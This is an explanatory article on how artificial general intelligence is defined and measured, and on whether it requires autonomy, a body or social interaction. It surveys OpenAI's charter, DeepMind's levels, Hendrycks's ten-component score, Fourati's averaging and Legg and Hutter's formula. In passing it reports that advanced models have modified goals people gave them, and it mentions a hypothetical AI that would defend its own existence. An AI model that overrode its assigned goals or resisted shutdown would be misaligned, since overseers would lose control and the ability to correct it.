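# Artificial general intelligence: how it is defined, when it is expected, and whether it requires autonomy, social interaction and a body

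## What "general intelligence" and "requires" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence with abilities as broad as a human's. Researchers contrast it with narrow AI, which does one job or a few, such as playing chess or filtering spam. Several large AI companies say they aim to build AGI, but the field has no agreed definition of it. Some definitions list the work a system must be able to do, while others require an agent that sets its own goals and lives among objects and people.

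People who disagree about what general intelligence requires would also disagree about whether an imaginary "desk machine" is an AGI. This machine does expert research in any field where the work can happen on a computer. It reads the literature, writes the code, runs the analysis and drafts the paper, and it keeps this up through projects that would take a person months. It does other office work equally well. But it has no body, so it cannot pick up a cup, and it works only on what people give it. Nobody raised it, and it has no friends or rivals.

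*AGI: Definitions and Potential Impacts*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, defines AGI as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including months-long projects. An AI could meet this definition without a body or goals of its own. The test proposed by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak does require physical action, because the machine would have to go into an ordinary American home and make coffee. Roli and colleagues (2022) require autonomy. They hold that a truly general AI must find and refine its own goals without human help, a definition that Calderonio (2025) collects with several others in *The Start Button Problem*.

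These verdicts can differ even when everyone agrees on the facts about the machine. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a real dispute of this kind. When a research team claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, critics largely accepted the team's account of what the model did but disputed whether it counted as general intelligence.

### Where the term came from

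The earliest known definition of AGI comes from *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper about arms races. Gubrud wanted a name for AI that could replace people in nearly every part of industry and war. His AGI rivals or surpasses the human brain in complexity and speed, and it can acquire general knowledge and reason with it. It need not copy the brain, be "conscious", or have any competence that its job does not require. His examples include managing a mine, flying a plane and planning a battle. Feelings and social interaction play no part in the definition, which makes sense given his purpose, because a rival army has reason to worry about what the machine can do whether or not it has an inner life.

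The name spread by another route. In 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and they had no title for it. Goertzel's former colleague Shane Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book and a series of conferences carried the phrase to other researchers, and Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later. (The account is Goertzel's own, which Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, reprint.)

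Goertzel's circle used the word "general" to distinguish such systems from narrow AI, which behaves intelligently in one kind of situation. A general system adapts when its goals or circumstances change, and it carries what it knows from one setting to the next. This distinction doesn't specify how capable the system has to be. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, treats breadth and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (neural networks that learn to predict text) were general but barely articulate. Today many people use "AGI" for something both broad and superhuman, which is partly why some can claim that it arrived years ago while others are still waiting.

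Definitions of AGI usually set the required level at "human-level", but this standard is imprecise because people differ in upbringing, schooling and access to tools. Researchers also disagree on which tasks to count, how to combine the scores, and how much time and money the people and the AI may each spend. *The Relativity of AGI* concludes from this that the phrase names a sociological comparison (*The Relativity of AGI*, 2026) and cannot serve as a theoretical definition. A definition can still specify a comparison group and a type of work, as METR does with experts and non-physical work, but its meaning then depends largely on that choice.

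In Alan Turing's 1950 test, a human judge has a typed conversation with a machine, and the machine passes if the judge takes it for a person. Some recent scholars cited by Calderonio read the test as a thought experiment about machine thinking rather than a way to prove that a machine thinks.

### Where definitions differ

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues sort definitions of AGI and human-level AI by the choices behind them. Five of the eight rows in their summary table include the levels of AGI that Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, which grade a system by what it can accomplish. The philosopher John Searle, by contrast, argued in 1980 that running the right program is not enough for a mind. Attard-Frost (2023) wants to assess intelligence in its social setting, where agents interact. Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in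 a wide range of environments, and they take the goals as given. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), does not insist on generality because he is interested in whether machines match or exceed the results that human intelligence achieves.

| Where definitions differ | One answer | Another answer |
|---|---|---|
| Embodiment: must the system do physical tasks? | Yes: Wozniak | No: Morris and colleagues |
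| Sociality: does the measurement take place among other agents? | Yes: Attard-Frost | No: Morris and colleagues |
| Process or outcome: does it matter how the system works inside? | Yes: Searle | No: Morris and colleagues |
| Goals: does intelligence include working out which goals to pursue? | Yes: Roli and colleagues | No: Legg and Hutter |
| Generality: must the system be good at many kinds of thing? | Yes: Goertzel | No: Bostrom |

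The entry for Roli and colleagues comes from Calderonio's collection because *Unsocial Intelligence* lists no definition on that side of the question about goals. Zhu Song-Chun of the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence is on the same side, since he describes a self-directed agent among things and people.

Some positions are more nuanced than a yes or a no. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that Morris's group left out physical tasks without explaining why, although such tasks look no harder to measure than mental ones. But Morris's group accepts that physical abilities make a system more general, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out, and denies only that a system must have them. Generality also comes in degrees. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who write on the governance of AI agents, object that Morris's scheme distinguishes only "narrow" from "general",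 and they propose five levels, the highest of which covers all human cognitive tasks.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues offer one explanation for why informed people keep giving different answers. They think intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. OpenAI's 2018 charter, for example, defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work, and so treats other work as less important. A definition that leaves out the body ranks mental work above physical work. This explanation seems right, since no measurement can show which kinds of work matter, but some definitions are still better than others for a given purpose. A definition chosen to predict job losses, for instance, may predict them badly.

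### Three senses of "requires"

The claim that general intelligence requires a body, social interaction or goals of its own can mean at least three things, and evidence against one of them may not count against the others.

On one reading of "requires", a system without the feature would not be an AGI, whatever it could do. This is a requirement of meaning, and Roli and colleagues impose one for goals. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) goes further and argues that human intelligence emerges from biological, embodied and socially embedded processes, so the idea that machines could replace it is a category error. By that standard, the desk machine could improve forever without getting any closer. But the origin of human intelligence is a fact about people, and a further argument has to show that nothing with a different history could be intelligent.

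A requirement of testing is the claim that general intelligence can be verified only by tests that involve the feature. The assessment scheme in *Bridging Cognitive Architecture and Developmental Measurement for Artificial General Intelligence* includes autonomy as a heading, which covers whether an agent can generate goals and tasks without explicit instruction. The scheme also shows how hard such a test is to build. It divides autonomy into self-awareness, explainability and safe behaviour, and its proxies for self-awareness include whether a system can estimate its own uncertainty and withhold unreliable answers. The desk machine might do very well on these measures without ever having set itself a task.

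In the remaining sense, a feature is required for development if, in practice, nobody can build or train a general intelligence without it. One example is the claim that a machine will never properly understand "heavy" until it has lifted things. A milder, related dispute is about which methods work best, rather than whether any others can work at all. Rich Sutton argued in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) that building human-like processes into AI tends to work less well than general methods that improve with more computing power. Christopher Summerfield (2023) replies that lessons from human cognition would yield more useful and effective systems.

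If engineers trained the desk machine only on text and recorded video, then connected it to a robot, and it made coffee in one unfamiliar kitchen after another, that would refute the claim that learning to handle the physical world requires a body. The claim that testing requires a body would survive, and might even look stronger, because people needed to see the robot work in a kitchen to be convinced. Roli and colleagues would have no reason to change their minds, because the machine would still be making coffee on someone's instructions.

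The independence also holds in the other direction. Everyone could agree that the definition of "AGI" does not include having a body, and engineers might still find that every bodiless system fails at the same practical problems. Similarly, if a written exam predicted performance in kitchens very well, testing in kitchens would be unnecessary, but nobody could tell from the result how the successful candidates had learned.

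Blili-Hamelin and colleagues set out a possible argument for leaving some of these questions out of the definition. Whether human-like results need human-like processes is an empirical question, so it should not be settled by definition. The same applies to bodies. If a researcher includes a body in the definition because she expects systems without one to fail, the requirement adds nothing if she is right and hides their success if she is wrong. The argument does not apply to someone who wants a body in the definition for its own sake. That person has to explain why the term should apply so narrowly, and experiments would do little to settle that disagreement.

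### Grades of autonomy

"Autonomy" covers at least three abilities: carrying out a given task unsupervised, choosing one's own subgoals to serve a goal somebody else has set, and choosing one's own final goals, which are pursued for their own sake.

The desk machine might be told to find out whether a drug slows a disease. If it runs a prescribed analysis overnight with nobody watching, it shows unsupervised execution. If it decides that it needs another set of patient records and a new statistical method, it is choosing subgoals. It would be choosing a final goal if it dropped the drug study because it had come to care more about music history, and nobody's instructions had led it there.

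Engineers mostly have the first two abilities in mind. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) says that recent AI agents can all break a given goal into subtasks and carry out each one without direct human intervention. On the five-level scale in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), the machine gradually takes over the planning and even the interpretation of the goal, but the human owns the goal at every level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) puts "full autonomy" at the top of its scale, where a system can perform all tasks without oversight or control. A machine could fit that description even if somebody else had set all its final goals.

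Philosophers usually mean more by "autonomy" than engineers do. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, finds the engineers' usage oddly weak, because in philosophy an autonomous being decides its own goal or principle of action. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the terms "weak" and "strong" autonomy for the same distinction. An older scale by Zeigler (1990) includes both senses, rising from achieving set objectives, through adapting to changes in the environment, to developing objectives of one's own. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, adopt that scale and argue that nobody should let a system reach the top level without responsible human oversight. Their argument is about what people should build, so it doesn't settle whether AGI requires such autonomy.

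It can be hard for an observer to tell a new subgoal from a new final goal. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) distinguishes an agent's mission from the goals that serve it, which can change while the mission stays the same. A self-driving car, for example, gets a new destination with every trip but has to stay safe on all of them. Adewumi and colleagues point to reports of advanced models that modified the goals people had given them. Such a case counts as choosing a final goal only if the new goal did not serve another instruction or an aim left over from training.

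Autonomy is also separate from capability. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a developer can make a very capable agent stop at regular intervals for the user's feedback, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. So frequent requests for permission are poor evidence about a product's intelligence.

Calderonio also asks who starts the machine. He imagines an automatic car factory that runs only after a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots redesign the car to work without it. He argues that the robots decided nothing, because they were executing a program that allowed for adaptation from the start, whereas a complex organism can receive an input and not act on it. But a machine can start without a person and still not choose its own goals. If a timer started the desk machine every morning, the machine would have no more goals of its own than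 before.

### Company, emotion and a body

Social skill is the ability to deal with others, such as by negotiating, teaching, or working out what they believe and want (which psychologists call theory of mind). Social learning means acquiring abilities by living with others who correct, imitate and answer the learner. The desk machine might have considerable social skill without any social learning if it had picked up the skill from novels and letters. People wrote those texts, so in a loose sense it learned from people, but the texts did not respond to anything it did.

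"Sociality" in the table above has another meaning: where the measurement takes place. A machine that learned everything alone could still be tested in a social setting. Bostrom adds that the intelligence could belong to a group, such as a firm or all of humanity, rather than to any single member. Engineers can also use the word to mean little more than coordination. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* counts shared memory and dialogue between AI models as examples. Copies of the desk machine that exchanged messages would be social in that sense.

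*Unsocial Intelligence* has no row for emotion. The main distinction here is between understanding an emotion and having one. A system that reads a draft letter and predicts that the recipient will feel humiliated understands something about humiliation, but it need not be capable of feeling humiliated itself. Having an emotion such as fear can mean feeling afraid, or it can mean having an internal state that functions as fear does, for example by interrupting a plan and turning attention to a threat. An engineer could try to build such a state without taking a view on whether the machine feels anything.

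Confusion about whether general intelligence requires a body usually comes from failing to distinguish sensory data from the ability to act. A model trained on millions of hours of video receives a lot of information about how cups fall, but it can't affect what happens in the video. A system with a simulated body can push a simulated cup and learn from the result. This is embodied learning, even though the system has no physical body. A physical body would also expose the system to things the simulation's programmers left out, such as a wet floor or a cup with a cracked handle.

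## Definitions by range of cognitive ability

Most of the well-known definitions of AGI depend only on what a system can do, which makes the desk machine a strong candidate.

The best argument for defining AGI by range of cognitive ability is that ability can be tested. A lawyer can check whether a machine has drafted a sound contract, but there is no agreed way to check whether the machine was conscious while drafting it. "Levels of AGI", a Google DeepMind paper (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), rejects consciousness as a criterion for this reason.

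An AI system's abilities explain most of the effects that people hope for or fear from it. A publisher that replaces its translators with software judges the software by the quality and price of its translations. A hospital's losses from a cyberattack depend on what the attacker's AI could do.

A definition by ability does not depend on any theory of how minds work. Morris and colleagues point out that the transformer, the neural-network design behind modern language models, succeeded without learning in the way people do. Anyone who had defined AGI as requiring human-like learning would have had to ignore that success or change the definition.

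The argument supports defining AGI by abilities rather than inner processes, but it doesn't settle which abilities to include, such as whether making coffee should count. Ability alone is also not enough to transform an economy. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that a general technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and lead to complementary inventions before it changes society as a whole.

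### OpenAI's charter

In OpenAI's charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most of the work that has economic value. Morris and colleagues credit this definition with leaving open how the systems work internally and with offering economic value as a possible measure.

It is less clear what "highly autonomous" adds. Most paid work comes with a goal set by someone else. An accountant doesn't decide what her employer's accounts are for, but she works for days without supervision and decides which invoices to query. A system that outperformed her would also need to work unsupervised and choose its own subgoals. It would not need to choose its own final goals, and an accountant who abandoned the accounts to pursue something she cared about more would be worse at the job. A chief executive has a much vaguer goal, perhaps only to make the firm prosper, but her plans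 are still subgoals of it.

The hardest cases are novelists and some scientists, whose work is valuable partly because they choose what to work on. Even if those jobs require final goals of one's own, the charter's definition covers only "most" work, so a system could meet it without doing them.

In *The OpenAI Mission*, OpenAI co-founders Brockman and Sutskever repeat the charter's definition but write "automated systems" in place of "highly autonomous systems". The company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans" and doesn't mention autonomy. These differences also suggest that OpenAI didn't mean an AGI must choose its own final goals, because it would hardly have dropped that requirement so casually.

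The word "most" is harder to interpret. It could refer to most tasks, most jobs or most of what employers pay in wages, and a system might meet the definition under one reading but not another. The charter also doesn't exclude physical work, which is a large part of the economy. Morris and colleagues doubt that OpenAI meant to include it, because the company closed its robotics division in 2021. That is weak evidence, since a company can stop working on robotics without changing its definition of AGI.

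Economic value is also an imperfect guide to intelligence. Morris and colleagues mention artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, which markets reward only indirectly. They add that a system earns nothing until somebody deploys it, so a legal ban could keep a very capable system below the threshold. Reading "outperform" as "could outperform" avoids this problem. Economic value can also overstate intelligence. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues cite a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. They reply that the iPhone generates billions but is not generally intelligent.

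### Levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues replace the single threshold with a grid of performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches that standard. The examples below are theirs, from 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
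| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | None yet |

From level 2 upwards, the comparison group is adults who have the relevant skill. A machine's written English, for example, is compared only with that of people fluent in English, so "Competent" is a higher standard than the average of the whole population.

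A general system's grade is the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on a few. Morris and colleagues judged in 2023 that the leading language models were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at mathematics and factual reliability, which made them "Emerging AGI" overall. Several older definitions also fit on the grid. Morris and colleagues match the definition in OpenAI's charter to level 4, and Legg's description of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do fits level 2.

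The "general" column covers only non-physical tasks. Morris and colleagues note that most definitions do the same and that AI's physical abilities lag behind its other abilities. These points describe how the term is used and the current state of robotics, so they don't show that physical skill is inessential to general intelligence. Their definition doesn't require a body, but they allow that a system may need experience in a body to gain the knowledge that some cognitive tasks require.

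The definition requires metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking. A general system must be able to learn new skills and know when to ask for help. The proposed tests of metacognition include theory of mind, so the definition requires some social skill, though not social learning.

Autonomy has a separate scale, which describes how people and the system share the work:

- **Level 0:** a person does everything.
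- **Level 1:** the AI is a tool for minor subtasks, and the person keeps full control.
- **Level 2:** it is a consultant that does substantial work when somebody calls on it.
- **Level 3:** it is an equal collaborator, and the two sides coordinate goals and tasks.
- **Level 4:** it leads, and people give guidance or do subtasks.
- **Level 5:** it is a fully autonomous agent.

Greater ability makes higher levels of autonomy practical, but designers and users still choose which level to use. An Expert AGI could be used only as a consultant that answers questions. Even at level 5, Morris and colleagues expect the agent to know when to consult humans, and their example is a personal assistant. Such an assistant must work unsupervised and choose its own subgoals, but the user can still set the final goals. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates the scheme highly for stating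 precisely what part autonomy plays.

The grid's main weakness is that it has no test. Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks count or what share a system must pass, except that the share would be very high and probably below 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or choosing benchmarks, and that both remain tied to the institution that created the grid. Since Google DeepMind also builds the systems that the grid would rate, an outside body would be a better judge of whether one had reached level 2.

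### Ten components at ten per cent each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency". They specify the tests for this, and use human psychology to decide what to measure.

Their model is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which many intelligence tests follow. It comes from factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. The theory has three tiers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering which unrelated things were paired, at the bottom.

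*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the definition with a list of 16 broad abilities by Kevin McGrew, a psychologist and one of Hendrycks's co-authors. By its count, the definition omits six physical or sensory abilities. Smell, touch and the sense of one's own movement are on McGrew's list but not among the definition's ten components, which do include vision and hearing. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. Advocates of embodiment would dispute this boundary between mind and body, since a surgeon's skill depends on more than good fingers. One visual test comes close to the boundary, as it involves looking at a picture of a suitcase and working out which path the zip should follow.

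Each component is worth 10% of the total.

| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
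| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The most striking result is that both models scored zero on memory storage, because neither could keep what it had learned from one session to the next. The tests resemble ordinary requests to a colleague, such as summarising the ending of a draft shown the day before or formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed that week. Retrieval is a separate component that covers knowledge from training. Both models fluently produced ideas and words from that knowledge, but they also invented facts and so received none of the four points available for accuracy. One of the accuracy questions is about Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, which never happened.

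The totals are approximate because the definition describes tasks rather than fixing a set of questions, and anyone can do the grading by hand, so two careful graders may arrive at different scores. As of August 2026, the project page for *A Definition of AGI* still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Developers have released much stronger models since GPT-5, and the 57% score does not describe them.

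A score of 100% is also harder to reach than the verbal definition suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say it represents mastery of everything they test, which is more than a university education. Many graduates cannot do calculus or keep a musical beat, so they would score below 100%, though no one would doubt their general intelligence. The verbal definition therefore implies a threshold below 100%, but Hendrycks and colleagues don't give one.

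The score also does not measure everything that makes an AI important. Hendrycks and colleagues say it does not directly predict automation. They separately name a "Replacement AI", which would do almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones, and a "Self-Sustaining AI", which could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. Either of these, or an AI that can engineer a pandemic, could arrive before or after AGI. The safety argument for defining AGI by ability is therefore at least as strong a reason to track particular abilities as to track the total score.

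### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind published its own list in March 2026. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier tests covered too little of human cognition and compared machines with people too loosely. Morris and Legg are among the co-authors, and the framework is meant to provide some of the measurement that "Levels of AGI" lacked.

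Eight of its faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several basic faculties.

In Burnell and colleagues' framework, social cognition covers reading faces and tones of voice, theory of mind, and skills such as cooperation and negotiation. It also includes deception and persuasion, which they acknowledge could be harmful. In the Hendrycks definition, social intelligence is spread across other components, and theory of mind by itself is worth two points out of a hundred. A system with very poor social skills could therefore still score highly under that definition, whereas Burnell and colleagues would regard the same failure as proof that it cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Both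 groups test social skill without requiring social learning.

The framework also counts motor control, whether of a living body or of robotic parts, as part of generation, and setting and maintaining goals as part of executive functions. It doesn't require a body or final goals of the system's own, however. Burnell and colleagues say that the importance of touch and smell for intelligent behaviour remains unclear, and they define goal-setting as a way to organise action, which could mean subgoals. They exclude speed from the ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware, although they still want evaluators to measure it. Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a weight of 10%.

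To evaluate a system, researchers would give it many tests of each faculty, kept private so that it could not have seen the answers in training. They would give the same tests, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults who have completed secondary school. The resulting profile would show what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty. A system's rating depends on the comparison group. An AI that writes legal arguments better than most adults may still be worse than most lawyers, so it could be above the median in this framework and below "Competent" on the same task in "Levels of AGI".

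Burnell and colleagues illustrate the method with three hypothetical systems but do not score a real one. They say good tests are missing for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a public contest to build evaluations for the framework.

### An average or a minimum

A system with full marks in nine of the ten Hendrycks components and zero for long-term memory storage would score 90%, since each component is worth 10%. It would struggle with the drug study from the previous section, even though its score makes it appear close to AGI. If it read two hundred papers on Monday, it would remember none of them on Tuesday, and by the next session it would have forgotten every correction a colleague had made.

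Hendrycks and colleagues raise this example themselves. They call the condition a form of "amnesia", admit that the total score could mislead, and recommend publishing the whole profile beside it. They also compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest part limits its power. That comparison is an odd way to support an average, because high scores in an average can make up for a low one.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strengths compensate for weaknesses without limit. He proposes a family of averages in which a single number, *p*, controls how much compensation to allow. Write each component's score as a fraction of full marks, from *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. Then raise each score to the power *p*, take the ordinary average of the results, and raise that average to the power 1/*p*:

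M(*p*) = [(*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*]^(1/*p*)

When *p* = 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores pull the result down more. At *p* = 0 the formula gives the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. At *p* = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, and as *p* falls without limit the result approaches the lowest single score. Fourati's measure averages the results for every *p* from −1 to 1. The GPT-5 column below starts from 58% because he used a total one point higher than Hendrycks and colleagues now give. The figures for the amnesic system come from applying his formula to the example.

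| Rule | Amnesic system | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 90% | 58% |
| Halfway to geometric (*p* = 0.5) | 81% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 25% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's combined measure | 38% | 24% |

The same ten scores can therefore give very different overall results, depending on how they are combined. Even the geometric mean depends on an arbitrary choice that no experiment can settle. A single zero would make the mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks. If he had used one hundredth, the amnesic system's geometric mean would be 63%.

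Fourati argues that his 24% score for GPT-5 is closer to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2 than 58% is. Versions of GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on this set of abstract puzzles. This is weak support for his formula, because percentages on different tests don't share a scale, and a harder set of puzzles would have favoured an even stricter formula.

A strict minimum would put a blind scholar's general intelligence at zero, because she would score zero for visual processing. An average is also flawed, because it deducts the same ten points for blindness as for being unable to retain anything new. Sight is one source of information among several, whereas a system that cannot store new memories will struggle with almost any long task. Burnell and colleagues recognise part of this when they say that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently.

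A minimum also depends on how finely the tester divides the abilities. GPT-5 scores 6 out of 10 for auditory processing, but Fourati shows that the geometric mean of the skills within that ability is almost zero, because the model scored nothing for rhythm, musical judgment or telling speech sounds apart. With enough subdivisions, nearly everyone would score zero on something. The divisions affect averages too. McGrew lists long-term storage and retrieval as one ability, while Hendrycks and colleagues split them into two components. If they had kept a single memory component, with half its marks for storage, the amnesic system would have scored about 94%.

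Burnell and colleagues require a system to match people on all ten faculties, which is close to taking the minimum score across faculties. They would still have to choose between an average and a minimum when combining the many results within each faculty into one score. Their standard is stricter than it sounds, because if the ten faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median on all of them. The true proportion is larger, since people who are good at one tend to be good at others, but a system that beat the median on all ten would still be more evenly capable than most people.

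An average is useful for tracking progress because it changes when any ability improves. A better rule for deciding whether a system is an AGI is to require a minimum level in the abilities that most other work depends on, such as learning, memory and reasoning, and to be more tolerant of gaps in a particular sense or skill. Morris and colleagues similarly require the ability to learn new skills, but success on only most other tasks. The amnesic system would probably fail their definition despite its 90% score.

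### Human tests and artificial minds

One objection to giving machines human test batteries is that these tests rely on patterns found in human minds, and a machine's answers may come from a process with quite different patterns. For example, psychologists ask people to repeat a string of digits because those who do well tend to do well on other tests of memory and reasoning. A cheap computer can repeat a million digits, but that doesn't show what else it can do. Morris and colleagues share this concern and say that researchers must check whether psychological tests are suitable for computers before using them to measure AGI.

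Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a list of the parts of general intelligence has to start with humans, because they are the only example of it. They also test many narrow abilities separately, because a machine can sometimes complete a broad task by using a strength to compensate for a weakness. They advise evaluators to guard against memorised answers by rephrasing questions and trying similar ones that the model is unlikely to have seen. They consider success on a particular dataset usually necessary, but not proof that the system can do the task.

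These precautions help establish whether a machine has the ability a test is supposed to measure. They don't justify inferring its other abilities from that one, as psychologists do with people, and the published scores suggest that the inference fails. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, a combination that would be extraordinary in a healthy adult.

A definition by range of ability may not need to assume that the abilities are connected. Someone who wants to know whether a system can do mathematics, remember a conversation and understand a joke can test each separately. But each test must then be worth passing for its own sake. Reading a warranty document clearly is, but drawing as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds is harder to defend. Burnell and colleagues concede that researchers still need evidence of how the faculties they list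 relate to practical work. François Chollet's approach, which measures how efficiently a system learns rather than how many skills it has, is partly a response to the same difficulty.

The problem is sharpest with tools, some uses of which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions". A model with no lasting memory can work from a huge amount of text supplied at the start of each session, and a model that misremembers facts can search for them. Hendrycks and colleagues accept neither as a substitute for memory. They seem to be judging how a system works, although their definition was supposed to depend on what it can do. Their better argument is that carrying the past along as text takes a lot of computation, overloads the model's attention and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. If so, a long enough task would expose the weakness without anyone having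 to examine how the model works.

Burnell and colleagues prefer to evaluate the whole system, including its built-in tools and its harness, the software around a model that gives it memory and ways to act. They acknowledge that a model would then seem to become more intelligent whenever somebody wrote better software for it, much as a person might seem cleverer with a calculator. Internet search would also turn a test of historical memory into a test of searching. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison group get the same tools.

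Whether to allow tools should depend on what the tester wants to know. An engineer diagnosing a failure needs to test the model's memory without notes. To decide whether the desk machine meets a definition by ability, the tester should let it keep its notes and give it a months-long project. If it remembers in March what a colleague corrected in January, and changes its work accordingly, it has the ability, even if the memory is stored in files rather than in the neural network.

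## Definitions by learning and the achievement of goals

In a project that lasts for months, the desk machine will eventually encounter something nobody prepared it for, such as an instrument that behaves oddly or a field of research that didn't exist when its training ended. Some researchers think intelligence is the ability to cope with such unfamiliar situations. They consider even a very long list of mastered tasks weak evidence of intelligence, because a system can master each task through heavy practice, or through its designers' cleverness, and still fail at the next one.

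### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter give a formula for their definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. They wanted a measure that would apply to any agent. They had already pointed out in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* that tests written for people are no use for a monkey or a new learning algorithm.

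In their set-up, an agent takes one action at a time. After each action the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as possible. The environment could be a maze, a card game or a stock market, and the agent has to work out which from what happens. Its intelligence, written Υ, is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ

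- **π** is the agent, or strictly the rule by which it picks each action from everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward cannot exceed 1.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, averaged over chance events. It lies between 0 and 1.
- **K(μ)** is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
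- **2^(−K(μ))** is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5. A narrow agent gets full reward in the simplest one and nothing in the others, while a broad agent gets a reward of 0.6 in all three.

| Complexity | Weight | Narrow agent: reward × weight | Broad agent: reward × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
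| 2 | 1/4 | 1 × 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.075 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.6 × 0.03125 = 0.019 |
| **Υ** | | **0.25** | **0.244** |

The narrow agent scores slightly higher. In the real measure it would do much worse, because the sum has infinitely many terms and the agent would earn only one of them. But the toy case shows how heavily the formula favours simple environments. A perfect score in the most complex of the three would add only an eighth as much as a perfect score in the simplest.

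Legg and Hutter defend this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that defence. The weights must decline somehow, since equal weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity, but they don't have to follow the order of simplicity. A hospital ward would take an enormous program to simulate, so it counts for almost nothing in the sum, although people care far more about how an agent performs there than in a two-bit world. A defender could answer that an agent which succeeds in many simple environments must be good at finding patterns, and that this skill will carry over to hospitals. That may be true, but it is a prediction about agents that the formula doesn't guarantee.

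Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. To prove that a program is the shortest one that simulates an environment, you would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those never stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. Complexity also depends on the programming language. Chess is a simple environment in a language with a built-in command for it. A change of language that adds ten bits to an environment's complexity divides its weight by 1,024, so two reasonable languages could rank the same agents differently.

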